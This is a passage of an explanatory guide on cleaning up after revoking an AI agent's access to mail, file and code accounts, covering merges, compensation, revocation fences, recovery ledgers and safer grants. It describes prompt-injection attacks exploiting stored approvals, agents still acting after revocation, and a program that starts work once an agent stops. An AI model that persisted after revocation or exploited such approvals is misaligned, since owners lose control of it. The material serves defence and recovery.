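Without the version from just after the agent finished, the owner can see that B, C, D and E differ from the original set, but not who changed them. If nobody saved that version, the owner may be able to reconstruct it from the provider's log and the agent's run log.

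Now suppose the owner had also edited B after the agent did, adding a second supplier, Hillside.

| Part of rule B | Before the agent | Just after the agent | Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Northgate | Northgate | Northgate and Hillside |
| Folder | Accounts | Archive | Archive |

All three versions of B are now different. Restoring the original would drop Hillside, and keeping the current version would keep the agent's choice of folder. Merging the two parts of the rule separately produces a rule that sends both suppliers' invoices to "Accounts". This looks right, but the owner may have added Hillside because its invoices belonged in "Archive", so only the owner can confirm it. If the owner had changed the folder too, say from "Archive" to "Paid", even a merge by parts would hit a conflict that only the owner could resolve.

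A merge can also succeed and still produce rules that don't work together. If E had acted only on messages that D labelled, removing D would have stopped E from working, even though nobody had edited the same rule twice. The order in which mail rules run can matter too. After a merge, the owner should read the whole list of rules and send a few test messages.

For a single setting, such as a reply-to address, the owner only needs to check whether it still has the value the agent gave it. If it does, the owner changes it back. Otherwise, the owner finds out who has changed it since. When Waghmare and Sufi tested this approach on a database, it restored the agent's entry if someone had later changed a different entry, and did nothing if someone had changed the same one.

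### Recording what people meant to do

The conflict over rule B arises because saved versions show what a rule contained, but not what the person editing it wanted. Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built an email store that records users' requests as well as its own contents. They wanted administrators to be able to recover from mistakes such as a badly configured spam filter. Recovery has three steps:

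1. **Rewind.** The system returns all its stored data to a point before the mistake.
2. **Repair.** The administrator fixes the cause, with no limit on what they can change.
3. **Replay.** The system carries out the users' later requests again on the repaired store.

A program between the users and the mail server records each request, such as one to delete a particular message. It gives every message a permanent identifier because the mail server's identifiers can change. When the recorded requests are replayed, mail that a faulty filter lost can arrive normally, and users keep the folders they have created since.

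For the mail rules, replay would start with A, B and C and repeat the owner's later requests. If the log contains "add Hillside to rule B", rule B ends up with both suppliers and the "Accounts" folder. If it contains only the full text of the edited rule, replay also brings back the agent's "Archive" folder. Recording requests therefore helps only if the log shows the specific change the owner made. Brown and Patterson's 13 types of request cover common mail actions but not account configuration, so replaying rule changes would mean extending their system.

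The administrator would also have to remove the agent's requests from the log before replaying it. The design allows this, but those requests may be hard to identify if the agent acted under the user's name.

If replay changes something a user has already seen, the store detects the change and puts an explanation in the user's mailbox. If a user deleted a message after reading it and replay changes its contents, the store cancels the deletion and lets the user decide again whether to delete it.

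What an outsider already knows can limit an undo, as with undeliverable mail. The store immediately notifies the sender that delivery has failed but will be retried, typically for four hours. If the administrator fixes the fault within that time, the message goes through. After sending the final failure notice, the store won't deliver the message even if it can, because the sender may already have acted on the failure.

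Brown and Patterson tested the store with simulated traffic from 10,000 users. It added about half a second to a typical mail-reading session, and a 120-gigabyte disk could hold about three weeks of requests. Rewinding took just under ten minutes. Replay ran at 1.3 times the speed of the original peak traffic, so half an hour of requests took about 23 minutes to replay. They had not yet tested whether the store helped human administrators, and they did not attempt to unsend mail.

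An account owner can't add such a system to Gmail or Outlook. But before merging anything, the owner can ask colleagues why they made their later edits. Their answers provide some of the information that a list of settings lacks.

### Repairs need their own authority

An agent's task may involve steps in several services. For example, an agent setting up a contractor might create an account, share a project folder and book a training course. If the company cancels the contract, it has to deal with all three.

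*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) addresses a similar problem in databases, where one long transaction can delay many short ones. It proposes splitting the long transaction into a series of smaller ones, called a saga, so that other work can go on in between. The database system guarantees that either the whole series finishes or compensating transactions make up for the steps that were completed. It can't simply erase those steps, because other people may already have relied on them.

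The company could cancel the course, close the folder and then remove the account. Working backwards is usually safest, because later steps may depend on earlier ones. If the course is booked in the contractor's name, deleting the account first could make the booking harder to cancel.

A database system can run its own compensating transactions, but an agent can't once the owner revokes its grant. Compensation is a new action, and the service checks whether the person or program requesting it has permission now. The agent's old permission might not have been enough either. An agent with only `Mail.Send` could send forty customers the wrong date but couldn't read their replies to see who needed a correction. The original approval may also not cover the repair, particularly if cancelling the course costs money.

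The owner shouldn't reconnect the agent to clean up, because that would also restore its other permissions. It is safer for a person with the necessary rights to carry out each step. If there are too many steps to do by hand, the owner can authorise a separate tool with only the scopes the repair needs, then remove its grant.

Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich (2013), in *Asynchronous intrusion recovery for interconnected web services*, built a system called Aire that treats a repair as a request needing its own permission. Each participating service runs Aire, which logs the service's requests, responses and database activity. When an administrator identifies a bad request, Aire works through these steps:

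1. It rolls back the database entries that the request changed.
2. It reruns the later requests that those changes affected, leaving out the bad one.
3. If this shows that the service sent incorrect information elsewhere, it sends the other service a repair message.
4. The other service checks whether to allow the repair and, if so, begins the same process.

Repair messages preserve unrelated later work without a full rollback. A message can replace or delete an old request, add one that should have been made, or correct an old response.

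Each service sets its own rules for accepting repairs and may require stronger proof of identity than usual. Chandra and colleagues suggest that a platform such as Facebook might refuse a repair from an app that the user has since uninstalled, and a revoked agent's repair could be refused for the same reason. If the service requesting a repair no longer has the user's credentials for the receiving service, Aire holds the repair until the user signs in and supplies them, while other services continue their own repairs.

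Chandra and colleagues knew of no real attacks that had spread between web services in this way, so they built four, including one based on a flaw in Facebook's use of OAuth. Aire recovered from all four. On a question-and-answer site, Aire increased processor use by 19 to 30% and stored 6 to 9 kilobytes per request. *Automated intrusion recovery for web applications* (2013), an MIT doctoral thesis that covers Aire and two related systems, reports that recovery takes a fraction of the original running time when an attack affected few requests.

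Aire can't repair a service that doesn't run it, and the prototype can't follow changes that spread through a user's browser. When Aire can't pass on a repair, it notifies the administrator, who has to take over. An owner cleaning up after an agent will probably have to do most of this coordination manually, and can keep a list of outstanding repairs, with the service involved and the person who has to approve each one.

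Research on agents has done little to fill this gap. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents that keep information or commitments between tasks, and finds more work on storing and retrieving that information than on governing or recovering it.

### Changes the owner asked for

The owner may have wanted some of the changes the agent left behind. Suppose an owner asks an agent to forward customers' mail to a colleague during a holiday from 3 to 21 August. On 10 August, the company switches to another assistant and revokes the agent's grant. Revocation ends the agent's permission to act, but it doesn't show that the owner didn't want the forwarding rule. Deleting the rule would leave customers without an answer for the rest of the holiday.

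For each lasting change, the owner can ask four questions:

1. Did someone with the right to decide ask for this effect? The owner's memory or a message that the agent couldn't alter is good evidence. The agent's own statement that the user requested it is not enough.
2. Does the change do only what that person asked for? The owner should compare the people, messages or files it covers, and its dates.
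3. Does anyone still need it?
4. Can it stay without giving the agent or an unapproved person access?

If all four answers are yes, the owner should keep the change. Otherwise, the answer that failed suggests what to do:

| What the owner finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| The rule forwards customers' mail to the colleague, and the owner is still away | Keep it until 21 August |
| The rule forwards all mail, including payslips | Limit it to customers' mail and deal with the extra disclosure |
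| The owner has come home early | Remove it |
| The rule uses the colleague's private address, which the company hasn't approved | Replace it with a rule that uses the work address |
| Nobody remembers asking for it | Disable it while the owner makes enquiries |

An owner who wanted an API key, say for a weekly report, should still replace it if the agent may have kept a copy.

The reason for revoking the agent's access affects how much evidence the owner needs. After a routine change of supplier, recognising the rule may be enough. If the agent had been acting outside its instructions, the owner should look for the original request and compare it with the rule line by line.

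Someone also has to end any temporary change. The agent may have been due to delete the forwarding rule on 21 August, but it can't do so after its grant is revoked. The owner should set a reminder or ask the colleague to check.

The owner should answer these questions before running a merge, because a merge removes the agent's wanted changes along with the unwanted ones. In the earlier example, the merge deleted D, the rule for archiving delivery notices. If the owner had asked for that rule and still needed it, the correct final list would be A, B, C′, D and E.

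## Deciding when the recovery is complete

An owner who has finished the repairs may want to tell colleagues or customers that the problem is over. That could mean that the agent's old authority can't cause anything more, that the settings are back as they were, or that the owner has dealt with the information that got out. Each of these can be true without the others, so the owner should judge them separately.

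| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The revoked authority can cause nothing further | For every credential, job, message and rule the agent could have left, proof that it is gone, has expired or no longer works | Damage already done |
| The settings are restored | A record of the earlier settings, a comparison with the current ones, and a check that other people's later work is still there | Copies outside the account; credentials that nobody has found |
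| The disclosure has been dealt with | A list of what got out, with a replacement for each secret, a warning to each person at risk and an answer to each deletion request | Whether copies still exist |

A claim that settings have been restored should name the settings the owner compared. In their Git tests, Waghmare and Sufi compared file contents, the staging area and signs of an unfinished merge, but not Git's log of past positions. In a database test, deleting the agent's new table left an empty internal table behind. "The mail rules, forwarding addresses and delegates match the record from 1 March" is therefore a better claim than "the mailbox is restored".

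For some actions, the owner can't tell at first whether there is anything to repair. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a purchase request that times out. The shop may have completed the order, so sending the request again could buy a second item. The owner should ask the shop whether the order went through before repeating or cancelling it.

### When nothing more can happen

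The first claim is the hardest to prove because it is about the future. Zhu and Wang call the condition authorization quiescence, which means that nothing that relies on the revoked authority can still take effect.

In their example, a queued message takes effect after the operator has cancelled the task, revoked the token and seen the local process exit. The remote worker program that picks up the message acts under two separate authorities, A and B. The agent used A to queue the message and reserve something with a provider, and the worker can still turn that reservation into a booking. Shutting down the worker would prevent the booking, but would also stop the worker's legitimate work under B.

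Each of the operator's observations is true but proves less than it seems to:

| What the operator sees | What it proves | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| "Task cancelled" | The service accepted the request to cancel, or tried to carry it out | Work already under way could finish |
| The program has exited | That one program has stopped | Queued messages and remote tasks could still run |
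| The token is revoked | The issuer no longer accepts that token | Other credentials and accepted work could still take effect |
| One service has nothing pending | That service had no work left when it checked | A message from another service could arrive |

Zhu and Wang's method starts with a cut, a permanent record of the point where the old authority ended. Each period of authority has a number. If the agent worked under period 7, the cut retires 7, and nobody can issue or widen a credential under it again. The cut also freezes a list of the services involved and the messages in transit between them.

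The cut doesn't stop work that a service has already accepted. Each service therefore installs a fence, a check at the last point where it can still refuse an action, and from then on refuses anything that relies on period 7. A request that arrives after the cut but before the fence may still succeed, in which case the service must issue a receipt showing that it accepted the request before the fence. The service determines the order from its own log, so nobody has to match records from different companies.

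Messages in transit must be accounted for separately. One service may correctly report an empty outgoing queue because it has just sent its last message, while the next correctly reports an empty incoming queue because the message hasn't arrived. That message can still take effect. Zhu and Wang give every message its own identifier and require that each have exactly one outcome: a listed service accepted it, a fence rejected it, or it passed an enforced deadline.

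Comparing totals isn't enough. Suppose the frozen list contains messages M1, M2 and M3, and the services return three confirmations, for M1, M2 and M2 again. The totals match, but M3 has no confirmation.

The worker can continue under B if it explicitly switches the remaining task to B's authority and doesn't expand what the task is allowed to do. It isn't enough that B could have approved the task.

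When every fence is in place and every message has reached a final outcome, the method issues a certificate. The certificate covers only the listed services and doesn't reverse anything. If a service accepted a payment one second before its fence was in place, the payment stands, and getting the money back requires separate compensation.

### Services that nobody can certify

Suppose an agent has scheduled a job for Friday through an outside service that offers only a "Cancel" button. On Monday the owner presses the button and sees "Cancelled". The service may have deleted the job, or it may have marked the job as cancelled while a copy remains in a queue. The owner sees the same screen either way, so a verdict based on that screen will be wrong in one of the two cases.

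Any of these would give the owner something to go on:

- **An inventory**, meaning a complete list of pending work that would show the job if it still existed.
- **A fence**, which would refuse the job on Friday even if it still existed.
- **An expiry**, meaning a limit the service enforces on how long any job can last.

Zhu and Wang prove that no observer can reliably tell the two cases apart without such evidence. A service that doesn't offer any therefore has to count as undetermined, however likely it is that the job is gone. Waiting doesn't help unless the service enforces a time limit.

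### What the tests of this method show

All 17 of Zhu and Wang's test cases matched the outcomes they had registered. Only a fence stopped an already scheduled action, and the fence still held after a restart. A separately written checking program agreed with all 17 results and rejected all 44 records that Zhu and Wang had altered, even though they had recalculated the digital fingerprints to make the records look consistent.

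These results show that the software follows its own rules, but not that any commercial service does, because no real provider took part and the "effects" were harmless entries in a local record. The proof also depends on a complete list of services that each enforce their fence. Account owners usually can't arrange that, but they can still use the method to reach a verdict.

### A revocation that arrived but did not take effect

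Even when a provider confirms that it has delivered a revocation, the revocation may not have taken effect yet. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) studied tool gateways, programs that sit between agents and their tools and decide which requests to allow. A gateway may store an agent's permission locally and keep using it until it receives the revocation.

Liu and colleagues set up two receivers that each pass on revocation notices to four gateways. They then blocked one receiver's connection to its gateways and replayed 225 requests under the revoked authority.

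| Stage | What it means | Result with the blocked connection |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation | Yes |
| C1 | A notice is in the queue for delivery | Yes |
| C2 | The receivers have acknowledged the notice | Yes |
| C3 | The receivers have stored the notice | Yes |
| C4 | Every gateway enforces the revocation | No, only four of the eight |
| C5 | No forbidden action takes effect during a fixed period | No, 112 actions took effect |

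The four gateways that missed the notice allowed all 112 requests sent to them, which created 56 files and 56 database entries. When the researchers removed the block, all eight gateways refused every request. The researchers got the same counts in 30 repetitions on each of two separately built systems. The proportion of requests allowed, just under half, reflects how they divided the requests between the gateways, so it doesn't indicate how often revocation fails in practice.

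In a further test, an agent built on GPT-4.1 mini chose its own next steps. After a revocation that worked, it made 31 more requests across 20 runs, and the gateways refused them all. When the revocation notice got stuck, it made 344 requests, which all went through and resulted in 145 changes. In three of the 20 runs with a working revocation, the agent stopped before making another request. Liu and colleagues recorded those runs as having no exposure and did not count them as successful refusals. An owner should treat a log with no attempts the same way, because it doesn't show that an attempt would have failed.

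Their monitoring program also fixes the list of gateways and the observation period in advance, and doesn't end the period early. If a forbidden action has taken effect, a late confirmation from a gateway doesn't erase it. Similarly, if an old key worked on Tuesday and the owner deleted it on Wednesday, the record should still show Tuesday's use, and someone should find out what the key was used for.

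### A ledger with three verdicts

The owner can apply these ideas with an ordinary table, kept somewhere the agent could never edit. It has one row for each thing the agent could have left that might still act or let someone in. Each row gets one of three labels:

- **Closed:** there is evidence that the item is gone, no longer works or never existed.
- **Live:** there is evidence that it still works.
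- **Unknown:** the evidence doesn't settle the matter.

The labels then determine the verdict:

1. If any row is live, the recovery is **not complete**.
2. If no row is live but at least one is unknown, the result is **undetermined**.
3. If every row is closed, the recovery is **complete** for the items listed.

Zhu and Wang apply the rules in this order so that missing evidence about one service can't hide a known problem at another. The owner should write down the rows and the standard of proof before starting to count. myctrl.tools' *RC — Recover* copies the recovery goals from a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) framework, which also include using criteria to declare the end of recovery. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) applies that framework to security incidents.

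Suppose a company revoked an agent's access to an employee's Microsoft 365 account and a GitHub repository on 2 March. On 5 March, its ledger has 14 rows:

| Possible change | What the company found | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Refresh token | The company revoked all sessions, and the log shows a refused attempt since then | Closed |
| Access token | The longest possible token lifetime has passed | Closed |
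| Inbox forwarding rule | It is gone, and a matching test message stayed in the mailbox | Closed |
| Forwarding of the whole mailbox | Both forwarding addresses are blank | Closed |
| Mailbox delegates | All three permission lists contain only familiar names | Closed |
| Open link to a folder | The link no longer opens in a private window | Closed |
| Guest account | It is gone from the user list | Closed |
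| First deploy key | It is gone, and a connection with it fails | Closed |
| Webhook | It is gone from the repository's settings | Closed |
| Second deploy key | It is still listed, and something used it yesterday | Live |
| Power Automate flow | It is still sending invoices to an outside address | Live |
| Job at a scheduling service | The service replied "Cancelled" but has no list of jobs | Unknown |
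| File export | The request timed out, and nobody knows whether it will run | Unknown |
| Task passed to another vendor's agent | The vendor hasn't answered | Unknown |

The company deletes the second key and the flow on 6 March. That changes the verdict, but not to "complete":

| Date | Closed | Live | Unknown | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 March | 9 | 2 | 3 | Not complete |
| 6 March | 11 | 0 | 3 | Undetermined |

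A verdict can also get worse. If the vendor replies on 9 March that its agent is still working on the task, that row becomes live and the verdict returns to "not complete" until someone stops the task.

An unknown shouldn't be treated as closed just because harm is unlikely. CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* told the most seriously affected agencies to proceed as if the highest level of administrator credentials on the affected server had been compromised, unless they could confirm that all their credential activity was harmless. A leftover reminder job doesn't call for anything so drastic, but it should stay on the ledger as unknown.

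The company can sometimes close an unknown row by cutting off the job's access, even if it can't see inside the scheduling service. It may know that the job uses a particular key to reach the company's files. If the company deletes that key and confirms that the file service refuses it, the job can't change those files even if it still runs. The row should remain unknown if the job could also act somewhere else.

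### Checks after the last repair

A setting that looks right may not behave as expected, so the company should test the rows it has marked closed.

The company sends the mailbox a message that matches the deleted rule, such as one from an outside address with "invoice" in the subject. The message should stay in the inbox, and the delivery log should show no forwarded copy. If the old rule applied only to certain senders, the test message needs to come from one of them, because the rule would not have acted on mail from anyone else.

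**Old credentials.** If the company has a copy of a deleted key, it can test the key with a harmless request, such as listing file names, from a computer the agent never controlled. The service should refuse the request. The company should repeat the test at every service that accepted the key, since the gateway experiment shows that one part of a system can refuse a request while another allows it. A test that tries to make a change should use a dummy file, and the company should check whether the file changed as well as whether the service returned an error. Without a copy of the key, the company has to rely on the last-use date and the provider's log.

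After a delay, the company takes a second inventory of all the rules, keys, links, accounts and jobs and compares it with the first. For the systems in this example, two days is a reasonable minimum, since it outlasts Microsoft's 28-hour tokens and the usual lag in the logs. A new item that nobody in the company created suggests that something still has access.

A second inventory can also catch work that starts because the agent has stopped. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), a paper on environments for testing agents, describes a program that begins a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from an agent. The best time to disable such a program is before stopping the agent, but an owner who doesn't know about it may not find it until the second inventory.

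### How long to keep watching

The maker of a widely used security tool found out in March 2026 how misleading a quiet period can be. Attackers had stolen a powerful access token from the GitHub automation of Trivy, an open-source security scanner made by Aqua Security. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) gives the dates:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late February | The attackers took the token |
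| 1 March | The Trivy team disclosed the incident and replaced credentials, but missed some |
| 19 March | The attackers used the remaining access to publish a malicious version; the team contained the attack about three hours later |
| 22 March | The attackers, who had regained access, published two more malicious versions |

If the team had replaced the credentials and then watched for two weeks, it would have stopped watching on 15 March, four days too early. The attackers were people with stolen credentials, so the case doesn't show how an ordinary agent would behave. But a forgotten key still works after 18 quiet days, whether a person or an agent holds it.

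According to Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634*, the team took a few days to replace the credentials, and the attackers could have used a token that was still valid to steal the new secrets. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* recommends revoking all the old credentials at once before issuing any new ones. If a company stored a new key where the agent could still read it, that key belongs on the ledger too.

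The watching period should depend on how long each unknown item could lie dormant. For the three unknown rows in the example, suppose the company learns the following:

| Unknown item | How long it could lie dormant | What would close the row |
|---|---|---|
| Job at the scheduling service | 30 days, because the service deletes older jobs | The end of the 30 days, or a list from the vendor |
| File export | 7 days, after which the service drops the request | The end of the 7 days, or a log entry showing what happened |
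| Task passed to another vendor's agent | No known limit | Proof that the task has ended, or that every credential it could use no longer works |

The count starts when the last credential that could have created or renewed the item stopped working. If that was on 6 March, the export row can close on 13 March and the scheduling row on 5 April, provided the services enforce those limits. If the export ran before then, the company also has to find out where the file went. The company should keep checking for a few more days in case log entries arrive late. Waiting will not close the third row, so the company has to get an answer from the vendor or cut off every credential the task could use.

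Some items act only when a particular event occurs, so no fixed waiting period is sure to reveal them. A rule attached to automatic replies, for example, may do nothing until the employee's next holiday. Instead of waiting, the company can turn automatic replies on briefly and send a test message.

A standard period is useful mainly when nobody can estimate how long something might stay dormant. According to HIPAA Journal, CISA's guidance after the SolarWinds attack set out steps for the 60 days after an organisation had removed the intruder, who had shown "extreme patience". Sixty days would normally include at least one run of a monthly job but could easily miss a quarterly one. If there are signs of an intruder, CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* (2025) introduces a tool for building a removal plan suited to the attack.

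The company can report progress while the result is undetermined. On 6 March, it could tell its staff that it has closed every route known to be live, that it doesn't yet know whether three others are live, and that the next review is on 13 March. It should report on the settings and the disclosed information separately, because neither has to wait for the scheduling service.

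## Granting access so that changes can be undone

The company could have shortened its 14-row ledger by deciding, before it connected the agent, what the agent could do, whose account it would use, what to save beforehand, which changes would need approval, when access would end and where to keep the record. Suppose the company now wants a new agent to read suppliers' invoices, file them in a shared folder and draft replies.

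### Permissions and accounts

The surest way to prevent a lasting change is to withhold the permission it requires. The invoice agent has no reason to change mail settings, share files or create credentials, so the company should leave out the scopes that allow these actions. For example, the permission table shows that `Mail.ReadWrite` allows filing and drafts but not inbox rules.

File access is harder to limit, because Google's `drive` and Microsoft's `Files.ReadWrite` scopes each allow both editing and sharing. An agent that needs one of them to edit a spreadsheet could also make it public. Scopes also don't limit an agent that works in a signed-in browser.

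Giving the agent its own account helps with both problems. The company creates a separate user for the agent, routes supplier mail to that account and shares one folder with it. A filter the agent creates then acts on its own mail, and an app password opens only its own account. In a browser, the agent can reach only what that account can reach. The logs also show the agent's name instead of an employee's. The folder should be read-only wherever that is enough, because someone who can edit a Drive folder can normally share it too.

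A separate account can make the agent a "confused deputy", a program that uses its broad rights for someone who lacks them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, discusses this problem. If the agent's account can open the payroll folder, an employee who can't open it could ask the agent what is in it. The account should therefore have no more access than the people who may give it instructions.

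### Saving the earlier state

Before the agent's first run, the company should save the mail rules, forwarding addresses, delegates, folder permissions, keys and administrator roles that the agent could affect (prior-state capture). It should keep these records where the agent can't edit them. If the company saves a second set when the agent finishes, it can use the three-way merge described earlier. Comparing the two sets also reveals new credentials, although it doesn't show whether anyone has used them.

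For files on a single computer, software could do this automatically. *NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a command-line program that takes instructions in ordinary language and saves the old version of every file it changes. Existing "overlay" systems hold changes in a separate layer, where other programs can't see them until the user accepts them. After that, the user can't undo them. NaSh would instead write changes straight to the files and keep the old versions in the layer. The user could work normally for weeks and then undo one command, or restore only some of the files it changed.

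The old versions take up disk space until the user discards them. NaSh could use version numbers to warn that someone has edited a file since the agent did, but it would be harder to detect that a program installed later depends on one the user is about to remove. Gyawali and colleagues describe a design but report no working version or test.

### Approving lasting changes

Some tasks require a lasting change, such as giving an auditor access to a folder. The company should have the agent ask before making such a change, stating what will change, whom it will affect, how long it will last and how to undo it.

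Many approval prompts don't explain what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents' handling of files, 31 of which involved such prompts. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. Timing also matters, because a check after a payment has been made or a message sent comes too late, as Shi and DiFranzo (2026) point out in *When Agents Act Unwatched*.

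The company also needs to know how long the agent will remember an approval. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Consent Outlives Context*, a September study, examined how eight production coding agents store approvals. Four of them save an approval as a rule that can permit later actions, but they save different amounts of detail:

- Goose saves only the name of the tool.
- Gemini CLI saves the basic command, so approving a change to one file's permissions also covers the same command on other files.
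- Codex saves the beginning of the command.
- OpenCode saves the exact command.

The researchers then measured what share of later actions would skip an approval prompt because of the user's earlier approvals. After one ordinary task, Goose's rules let all of them skip the prompt. Gemini CLI's rules did so for 12% after one task and 84% after 64. Codex and OpenCode reached only 12% and 11% after 64 tasks.

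Stored approvals help an attacker who hides instructions in something the agent reads. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 508 simulated attacks on six language models, using approval rules modelled on the real agents. None of the attacks succeeded without stored approvals. After 64 ordinary tasks, success rose to as much as 35.1% for one model, but stayed at or near zero for Claude Sonnet 5 and Llama 3.3, which rarely attempted the harmful action. For the other four models, the result depended on how closely a new action had to match an old approval:

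| What has to match | Attacks that succeeded after 64 tasks |
|---|---|
| The type of action | 11.4% to 35.1% |
| The action and a group, such as the recipient's mail domain | 1.6% to 11.6% |
| The action and the exact recipient, file or account | 1.2% to 3.9% |
| The task in progress | 0% |

The zero in the last row is largely a result of the design, because the harmful actions were never part of the current task. A drawback of the design is that the user has to approve the same action again in the next task.

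Zhang and colleagues also ran live tests on three of the agents, Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose. Across 55 cases, stored approvals raised the attackers' success rate by an average of 24.9 percentage points. Exact matching can't detect the change in these cases, because the approved action stayed the same while something it depended on, such as the contents of a script, had changed.

All eight are coding agents, but a mail agent that saved approvals by tool name would have the same weakness. If the owner approved a filter that labels newsletters, the agent could later create, without asking, one that deletes invoices. The company should therefore choose "allow once" for lasting changes and clear saved approvals when a task ends. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) proposes a stricter rule that each approval applies only to the evidence the approver saw and lapses after a set period.

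### Expiry dates and outside records

An expiry date ends a lasting change even if everyone has forgotten the change. If the auditor needs the folder until 30 November, access should end that day. Some items, including GitHub deploy keys and Drive links open to anyone, can't have an expiry date. For those, the company needs either a named person with a calendar reminder to remove them or a different way of giving access.

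Letting a credential expire ends an agent's access only if everything derived from that credential stops working too. Zhu and Wang say short-lived credentials can be relied on only if this holds and the issuer checks every use. Expiry dates therefore depend on leaving out scopes that let the agent create credentials.

Time limits also restrict a fast program less than a slow person. An agent that makes 100 changes a minute could make 6,000 before a one-hour token expires. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) simulates permissions that expire after a fixed number of uses as well as after a set time. In ten runs of a banking scenario, with authority passed down a chain of three agents, no permission exceeded its use limit. Even the fastest revocation method let some actions through after revocation.

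Finally, the company should regularly copy the provider's logs and the agent's run log to an account the agent can't reach. Surapani and colleagues list what an investigator needs to know about each action: whose authority the agent used, for which task, through which chain of delegation, on which service and under what limits. For lasting changes, the company should also record the old value, the new value and the approval. Shi and DiFranzo warn that such a record can expose employees' work to people who have no reason to see it, so the company should limit access to it.

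### What the measures leave uncovered

| Measure | What it prevents | What it makes easier to undo | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out scopes | Changes that need those scopes | Nothing | Changes and copying that the remaining scopes allow |
| Separate account | Most changes to employees' own settings and credentials | Changes within the agent's account, which the company can close | Changes to shared files; outside copies |
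| Prior-state capture | Nothing | Changed settings, permissions and files | Sent messages; use of new credentials; outside copies |
| Approval | Changes that the approver refuses | Nothing, unless the request includes a way to undo the change | Changes approved by mistake or never submitted; outside copies |
| Expiry dates | Use after the date | Forgotten keys, links and permissions, which end by themselves | Anything done before the date; outside copies |
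| Outside record | Nothing | Any reversible change, because the company can find it | The changes themselves; outside copies |

None of these measures can recover a copy that has left the account, so preventing disclosure requires limiting what the agent can read and send.

The limit on reading matters more, because the agent's operator usually receives whatever the agent opens. The mailbox in the earlier disclosure example held 18,400 messages. If 1,300 of them were supplier invoices and the company had routed only those to the agent's account, the agent could have exposed no other existing messages. The company should also search the material for passwords and keys before the agent sees it.

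On Microsoft's system, the company can withhold the `Mail.Send` permission, so that the agent writes drafts and a person sends them. This separation is harder with Google's `gmail.modify`, which includes sending. An agent that can't send mail could still pass on what it has read if it can browse the web or call other services.

### Undo routines built into services

What an owner can do from outside a service is limited. Gyawali and colleagues suggest that services should provide an "undo" routine for each action they offer. When an agent called the service, the reply would include an "undo context" with the information needed to reverse the action and any limits on doing so, such as a deadline. Some actions might be only partly reversible. For example, a cloud provider could shut down a server the agent had rented but keep the payment.

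A service that calls others would combine their limits and pass on the earliest deadline. Suppose an agent uses an events service at 10:00 to arrange a meeting. The service books a room that it can cancel until 18:00 and makes a payment that it can reverse until 12:00, so it would give the agent a deadline of 12:00. An owner who discovered at 15:00 that the meeting was a mistake could perhaps still cancel the room but could no longer undo the whole arrangement.

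With this, account owners would no longer have to research for themselves whether, and for how long, they can reverse a change. It is still a proposal that no service has adopted and no one has tested. If the agent's access has been revoked, the owner would also need a copy of the undo information and permission to use it.

### Checking for an inverse before acting

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built a check that runs before an agent changes anything. A person first writes down, for each tool, whether another tool can reverse its effect. When the agent proposes a change, POLAR looks for a sequence of actions that would undo it and gives each step a score from 0 to 1. A step that restores the earlier state exactly scores close to 1, one that only compensates for the change scores less, and an irreversible one scores 0. The score for the whole sequence, π, is the score of its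 weakest step, u:

φ(π) = min φ(u)

In the main test, POLAR rejected any change that scored below 0.80. A sequence whose steps score 1, 0.99 and 0.855 would therefore pass with a score of 0.855. Adding an irreversible step, such as a message to an outsider, would lower the sequence's score to 0.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, using six language models. The benchmark scored task completion from 0 to 1. POLAR improved the average score in 8 of the 18 model-business combinations. Four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on the airline tasks, but the stronger models often did worse. In the shop, one model's average fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges there, which customers may legitimately want.

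The test doesn't show that looking for an inverse caused the gain. In a separate airline run, Kang and colleagues removed most of the reversal rules, so POLAR refused nearly every change. The gain was 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Kang and colleagues also didn't carry out the proposed reversals to see whether they worked, and task scores don't measure how much harm the check prevented. If whoever writes the rules forgets that a tool also sends an email, POLAR may approve the tool's action as reversible.

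### Credentials that end with their parent

Services could also make derived credentials depend on the grant or agent that created them. HashiCorp Vault already does this for most of its tokens. *xChk* (2026) describes an identity system in which deleting an agent also revokes the agents below it and their API keys. Its developers report that this feature is in production use, but their report is not an independent test.

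*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes another design, in which "heartbeat-bound" child credentials work only while the parent keeps proving that it is active. If the proofs stop, the credentials stop working soon afterwards, without anyone having to send a revocation message. The delay depends on how often the proofs are due.

These designs would have closed the deploy-key rows in the company's ledger automatically. They wouldn't remove a mail filter or a public link, because neither is a credential. They also need the exception that Liu and colleagues make for anything with independent support, such as the invoicing service in the earlier example.

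### Habit, lost work and delay

People who see many approval prompts tend to stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to use the agent and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

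An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic, which sells the product, ran the comparison, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, but the result is still a good reason not to rely on approval alone. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

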